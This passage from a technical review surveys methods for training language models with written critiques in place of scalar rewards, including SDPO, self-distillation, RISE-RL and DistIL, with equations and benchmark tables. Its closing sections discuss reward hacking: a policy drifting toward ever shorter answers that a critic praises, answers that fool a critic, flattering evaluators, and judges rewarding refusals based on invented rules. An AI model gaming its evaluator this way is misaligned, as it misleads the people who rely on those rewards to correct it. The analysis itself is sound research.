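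Simply imitating 12,000 human critiques gave 61.4, below the untrained model's 62.9. With a larger base model, imitation improved on the untrained model but still did worse than verdict-only training. Ye and Benton had far more success with imitation, perhaps because their expert's evaluations were more uniform and included the reasoning behind each score.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of human critiques from none to 12,000 while keeping the same 60,000 preference pairs. The reward model's accuracy and the quality of its own critiques both rose as the number of human critiques increased. A stronger AI model had converted the human critiques into lists of points, so the lists may also reflect some of that model's judgment.

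## Critiques used to train the model itself

A reward model trained on critiques still gives the policy a single number. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead train the policy directly on the text of critiques. They all face the difficulty that critiques are available during training but usually not when someone uses the finished model. The aim is for the model to write the better answer without a critique, and improving an answer after receiving one doesn't show that it can.

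### Asking for outputs that earn praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put the critique in the prompt. They train what they call a feedback-conditional policy in three steps:

1. The original model answers many instructions, and a critic comments on each answer.
2. The researchers place each critique before its instruction and train the model to reproduce the answer that received it.
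3. They prompt the model with praise, collect fresh critiques of the new answers, and train on those pairs in the same way.

For an instruction $x$, an answer $y$ and its critique $c$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\big].$$

Bad answers are still useful for training, because the model learns them as examples of what gets a negative critique. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the trained model's accuracy was 17.1% when the prompt contained a wholly negative critique and 68.5% when it contained a positive one.

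With unlimited data, the policy would follow Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(y \mid x, c^+) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,P(c^+ \mid x, y),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $c^+$ is the praise in the prompt. Suppose 10% of the model's answers are correct and clear, 50% are correct but rambling, and 40% are wrong. The critic writes "correct and clear" about 80%, 10% and 5% of these answers respectively. Asking for that comment raises the share of correct and clear answers to 53% and lowers the share of wrong ones to 13%.

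Luo and colleagues also show that this target is the best policy for a scalar reward, $\log P(c^+ \mid x, y)$, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Once a developer has chosen the praise to ask for, the verbal feedback is equivalent to one number per answer. Any advantage over scalar training must come from how the model learns or from the developer's freedom to ask for something else later.

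The main experiment was a fair comparison because GPT-5-nano both wrote the critiques and gave the scores that trained the GRPO baseline. Training with critiques raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 27.0% to 38.7%, and GRPO raised it to 38.4%. On three general reasoning tests, the critique method reached 47.8%, while GRPO reached 43.9%, or 47.5% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on correct answers. Critiques thus did about as well as scores, but the critique method also used scores. The researchers picked one correct and one incorrect answer per prompt for the first round of critiques, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques counted as praise.

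### Comparing the model with and without the feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback to find the faulty parts of an answer. In their method, SDPO, the model answers a prompt $x$ and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message from a program. The researchers then add the feedback to the prompt and have the same model recompute the probability of every token in its original answer. They call the model with this extra information the self-teacher. Training moves the ordinary model's predictions toward the self-teacher's by minimizing

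$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

where KL measures the difference between two distributions, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$, and the self-teacher stays fixed during each update. This is equivalent to giving each possible next token $v$ the advantage

$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

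In one example, a user asks for a Python function that lists the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range that ends at n + 1, so the list includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the feedback lowers the probability of the plus sign from 90% to 30%, that token gets an advantage of −1.1, while tokens that the feedback doesn't affect get about zero. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

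The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many outputs. According to the paper, training and validation used the same problems, and a random half of the unit tests provided the feedback. The result therefore measures how well and how quickly the model learned to solve those problems, not whether it could solve new ones.

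Besides error messages, the self-teacher received a successful solution if another attempt at the same problem had produced one. In 60-step runs, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with solutions alone and 48.3% with both. Error messages alone did no better than GRPO, although GRPO's figure comes from a longer run.

Hübotter and colleagues ran a control that separates the effect of the feedback's content from the effect of giving each token its own advantage. They averaged SDPO's advantages over all the tokens in an answer, so that each answer received a single number, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO. Some of the benefit therefore came from the information in the feedback, and remained when the feedback was reduced to a scalar.

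SDPO also worked without written feedback. On science questions and tool use, the self-teacher received only a successful attempt at the same question. SDPO reached 70.2% accuracy overall on new questions of the same kind, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO did better on biology with both models tested. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback in its prompt. It did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, but its advantage grew with model size. In a further test, Qwen3-8B trained on one very hard programming problem at a time. GRPO can't learn from such a problem until an attempt succeeds. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt.

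### Revising the answer and predicting the critique

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model try again after each critique. They test two ways of using these exchanges to improve the model's first answers.

In their version of self-distillation, the model writes an answer $y_0$, receives a critique and writes a revision $y_1$. Training then treats the revision as a response to the original prompt, without the critique, and gives it the advantage

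$$A = R(y_1) - \text{mean of } R(y_0),$$

where $R$ is the reward and the mean covers the whole group of first answers. If one of four first answers is correct and all four revisions are, each revision gets an advantage of 0.75. Comparing the revisions only with one another, as GRPO normally would, would give zero and teach the model nothing.

The other method, feedback modeling, adds a second task to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model learns to predict the critique $c$ of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by minimizing $-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$. This doesn't show the model a correct answer, so the benefit is less obvious. Song and colleagues point out that rewards are rare on hard tasks. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the model gets about one useful reward per 1,000 attempts, but it gets a critique for every failure. In an idealized analysis with a fixed set of outputs, they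 show that predicting critiques can improve parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards hardly affect.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times as large, wrote the critiques. The table shows the quality of first answers, written without a critique. Scores are percentages, except in the last two rows, which are out of 10.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
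|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path puzzles | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500, after DeepMath training | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The models in the third column of results had the same critiques in their prompts during training, but on two of the three puzzles this did not improve their first answers. They had learned at most to use criticism when given it, which confirms that the training objective has to teach the model to apply what the critique says when it sees only the original prompt.

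Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well, so the chance to try again does not explain the whole gain. But a critic much more capable than the learner can pass on knowledge in its comments, which a correctness reward cannot do. The comparison with GRPO therefore partly measures the benefit of help from a stronger model.

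*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu et al., October 2026) combined SDPO with feedback prediction for agents that use tools. The agent learns to predict what the environment will return after each action, and trains without task rewards. With Qwen3-8B, it beat GRPO by 4.1 percentage points and SDPO by 6.4 on simulated customer service. On AppWorld, which tests agents on tasks across several applications, it beat GRPO by 3.6 points and SDPO by 10.7. SDPO therefore did worse than GRPO on both tests, so its success on programming problems did not carry over to these longer tasks.

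### How far the gains reach

Most of these results come from new examples of the training task or, in SDPO's main test, from the same problems used in training. Only a few tests go beyond the training task. The WritingBench score in the table is for self-distillation.

| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | GRPO | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (Luo and colleagues) | IFEval, following instructions | 36.8 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
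| Programming (Hübotter and colleagues) | Average of four general tests | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.4 |
| Stories (Song and colleagues) | WritingBench, which includes other kinds of writing | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 |

Text feedback scores higher each time, but by small margins. The half-point difference on IFEval is too small to mean much. Training on programming problems made the model slightly worse at other tasks with either method, though less so with SDPO. WritingBench provides the best evidence of transfer, but the advantage over one-attempt GRPO was 0.79 points there, down from 1.97 on stories, and an AI judge gave the scores.

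### Words and scores in the same pipeline

The experiments above change several things at once when they replace a reward with text. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is better controlled, although its policies move simulated robots and vehicles instead of writing text. The policies learn from a few expert demonstrations and many imperfect ones. A program with hand-written rules describes each action in three parts: how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how to move.

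The training has three steps:

1. A small language model, the captioner, learns to produce these descriptions from a situation and an action, using all the demonstrations.
2. The researchers freeze the captioner.
3. The policy proposes an action in a situation from an expert demonstration. The captioner computes how probable the description of the expert's action would be if the agent took the proposed action instead, and training adjusts the policy to raise that probability.

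The policy minimizes the usual error in imitating the expert plus a multiple of

$$\max\big(0,\; \ell(\hat a) - \ell(a^E)\big),$$

where $\hat a$ is the policy's action, $a^E$ is the expert's, and $\ell$ is the captioner's average negative log-probability for the expert's description. If the description is about moving toward a box and the policy moves away, the captioner finds the description improbable. Because the captioner is a neural network, the training algorithm can calculate how to change the movement to fix this.

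Yang and colleagues compared this method with a version that reduces each description to one reward and another that keeps the three parts separate but represents them as categories instead of sentences. They ran each version with a simple network and with a diffusion policy, which builds an action by gradually removing noise. The table averages the paper's success rates over eight tasks, each with five training runs.

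| Extra training signal | Simple network | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| None, expert imitation only | 71.8% | 79.1% |
| One reward | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Three categories | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Descriptions in words | 79.2% | 82.6% |

Separating the reward into three categories added only about one point, while putting the categories into words added three to five. With the simple network, much of the difference between words and categories comes from one task, hammering a nail. The network succeeded at it 99.2% of the time with words and 75.6% with categories, which was worse than plain imitation. Without that task, words lead categories by 2.4 points. Categories did better than words in some comparisons where the supposedly expert data contained many poor demonstrations. In the worst such case for sweeping a block, categories reached 88.7% and words 72.0%.

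The comparison keeps the demonstrations and the type of policy the same and changes the form of the label. The paper says that the categories encode the same information as the sentences, but also that the sentences make finer distinctions. If the information is the same, the advantage of sentences must come from how a pretrained language model represents them, perhaps because it represents similar descriptions in similar ways. Researchers usually claim a different benefit for critiques, which is that they contain more information than a score.

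Yang and colleagues also shuffled the descriptions at random among the actions in one task, placing a lid on a box. With the simple network, success fell from 80.4% to 55.6%, about the same as with no descriptions at all (54.8%), so the descriptions helped only when they matched the actions. Removing only the part that judged whether the action was good lowered success slightly, to 79.6%. Most of the benefit came from describing the agent's progress and how it should move, information that a score for the action's quality would leave out.

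### Naming the criteria a model keeps missing

When a rubric supplies the reward, the sum hides which criteria the model keeps failing. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, use the individual verdicts to guide further attempts. The model first answers each prompt several times without help, and GRPO trains it on the summed rubric score as usual. RISE-RL then gives each criterion $k$ the priority

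$$p_k = w_k \times (\text{number of answers that missed it}),$$

where $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. If the model misses a criterion of weight 5 in two of eight answers and a criterion of weight 4 in all eight, their priorities are 10 and 32, so the lighter one comes first. The method adds about five of the highest-priority criteria to the prompt and has the model answer again.

These guided answers could satisfy the named criteria at the expense of others. RISE-RL therefore scores them on the complete rubric and keeps only those that beat the average unguided answer. It then removes the criteria from the prompt and trains the model to produce the kept answers anyway. The loss for each token is

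$$-\log\frac{p}{p + 0.1},$$

multiplied by a weight that grows with the answer's improvement, where $p$ is the token's probability under the original prompt. The push on a token's log-probability is proportional to $0.1/(p+0.1)$, so a token with a probability of 1% gets about nine times the push of one with 90%. Training thus concentrates on what the model would not have written by itself. When guided answers stop gaining on unguided ones, the method drops the guidance and continues with GRPO alone.

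Hou and colleagues trained separate models for writing, chat, health and science. Across eight benchmarks, Qwen3-14B averaged 70.5 with RISE-RL and 67.2 with summed rubric rewards, while Qwen3-4B averaged 57.5 with RISE-RL and 56.2 with summed rewards. RISE-RL's extra attempts take more computing time, but in writing, the 4B model still scored 1.2 points higher than a baseline trained for about as long.

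Two of the benchmarks give better evidence of generalization than the rubric-based ones because they are multiple-choice tests, so a model can't raise its score by mentioning more checklist items. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, the 14B model scored 81.6% with RISE-RL and 78.2% with summed rewards. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 59.6% with RISE-RL and 56.0% with summed rewards.

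The choice of criteria mattered. In science, the 4B model averaged 63.1 with RISE-RL, 59.5 with five criteria picked at random, and 60.5 with the five criteria that had the greatest weights. It averaged 61.1 with the summed reward and no guidance, so guidance on the wrong criteria was worse than none. This result supports attribution by criterion more directly than the overall comparison does, because all the guided versions had the same kind of extra help.

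RISE-RL could also strengthen the bias toward coverage that harmed medical answers in earlier experiments with summed rubrics. In one health example, all eight of the untrained model's answers failed a criterion that required a medical disclaimer and a recommendation to see an obstetrician before travelling. No answers failed it after training with RISE-RL, but five of eight still did after training on the summed reward. The recommendation may be valuable, but the disclaimer may only add coverage, and HealthBench's usual score does not distinguish the two.

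### When a better teacher makes the student worse

Self-distillation assumes that a model with feedback is a good teacher for the same model without it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026), the researchers prove that the student can get worse even if the teacher earns a higher average reward. Under an idealized small step of size $\eta$, SDPO's objective changes the student's expected reward by approximately

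$$-\eta\,\text{Cov}\Big(r(y),\,\log\frac{\pi_S(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\Big),$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and the covariance is over the student's outputs. The reward falls if the outputs that the student favours more than the teacher does tend to be good ones.

The paper illustrates the problem using one excellent, one mediocre and one bad action. The table uses a step size of 0.1 and numbers chosen to show the effect. The last two columns give approximate changes in percentage points, one for SDPO's objective and the other for DistIL, the remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose.

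| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change with SDPO | Change with DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% | +3.8 | +4.0 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60% | 1% | −11.7 | −5.9 |
| Bad | 0 | 30% | 49% | +7.9 | +1.9 |

The teacher's expected reward is 0.505 and the student's is 0.4, but SDPO's step lowers the student's to about 0.38. The teacher almost never takes the mediocre action, so the logarithm becomes very large and the update sharply reduces the student's probability of taking it. Most of that probability moves to the bad action.

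DistIL instead minimizes the cross-entropy $-\sum_y \pi_T(y)\log \pi_S(y)$, which moves every probability one tenth of the way toward the teacher's. The student's reward then rises by one tenth of the gap, to about 0.41. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a small step raises the student's reward whenever the teacher is better on average, the student can represent the required change, and the situations the student encounters stay the same. The last condition is restrictive for language models, because changing an early token changes the context for every later one.

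They also identify a problem with how SDPO assigns credit to early decisions. It compares the student and teacher at each token but ignores how that token affects their later disagreements. In a two-step example, the student reaches an expected reward of 1/3 with SDPO and 2/5 with the full gradient. DistIL therefore adds a term that passes later disagreement back to earlier tokens.

In practice, SDPO often improves the student, so the failure in the proof is possible but not typical. On the four science subjects that Hübotter and colleagues used, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL, 73.0% with SDPO and 71.1% with GRPO. On the programming problems, it solved 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%, respectively. SDPO was also less stable. In biology, its share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell sharply after about 100 steps.

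A third test used maths problems that Qwen3-4B had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. GRPO learned nothing from them, while DistIL, which received full solutions as feedback, improved results on several competitions. These tests used correct solutions and program output as feedback, so they do not show whether DistIL would learn equally well from a judge's written opinions.

### Weak critics and critics that are easy to please

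Fluent criticism can be useless. In the robot experiments, Yang and colleagues had o4-mini, a general AI model, write the descriptions for the lid task. Its movement advice matched the rule-based advice only 18.8% of the time. With the standard captioner, the simple network succeeded 55.2% of the time, about as often as with shuffled descriptions. Luo and colleagues found their method less sensitive to how the feedback was written. When GPT-5-nano wrote like an ordinary user instead of a professional reviewer, average maths accuracy fell from 35.3% to 32.8%, still well above the untrained model's 27.0%.

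Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, train the critic as well. Their method, Bi-NAC, rewards the critic when the model's revised answer is correct. It poses two nested problems,

$$\max_\phi J(\phi, \theta^*(\phi)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta J(\phi,\theta).$$

Here $\phi$ is the critic's parameters, $\theta$ is the answering model's parameters, and $J$ is the expected correctness of the revised answer. So the critic has to produce comments that this particular model can learn to use. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with Llama-3.2-1B.

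| Critic | Answering model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 35.4% |
| Trained | Untrained | 38.0% |
| Generic instruction to think carefully | Trained | 39.6% |
| Trained | Trained | 41.8% |
| Trained with the nested objective | Trained | 46.6% |

GRPO without feedback reached 36.6%. The model behind the 39.6% result, which the paper calls fixed feedback, received the same generic instruction every time, so the figure doesn't show how well a competent frozen critic would do. Bi-NAC also keeps its critic after training, so its accuracy is that of the model and critic together and doesn't show that the model has learned to do without criticism.

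The evidence on reward hacking is mixed. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano eventually scored GRPO's outputs higher during training than those of the policy trained on critiques, although both policies were about equally accurate. They conclude that learning from words avoids reward hacking. The pattern fits that explanation, but GRPO's accuracy did not fall, and its outputs may have scored higher because they were clearer. Independent ratings of the answers could settle which explanation is right.

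The same paper describes a failure that closely resembles reward hacking. Some of the praise in the prompts mentioned conciseness. The model wrote shorter answers, the critic again labeled them concise, and training on those pairs shortened the answers further. The researchers had to remove all praise related to length. A policy can therefore drift toward a superficial quality even without receiving a score.

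By Bayes' rule, the feedback-conditional policy makes an answer more likely if the critic would praise it, whether the answer is good or merely fools the critic. A judge that gives high scores to refusals relying on invented rules would probably praise them in words too. SDPO does not favor praised answers in this way, but Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail to learn from misleading feedback.

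None of these methods labels a critique with its source, though RISE-RL does name the criterion that an answer missed. Adding source labels to a feedback-conditional policy would be simple, since the critique is already in the prompt. A developer could mark some comments as a physician's and others as a patient's, then ask for answers that a physician would approve. This would keep conflicting standards separate, but it could also teach the policy to flatter each evaluator.
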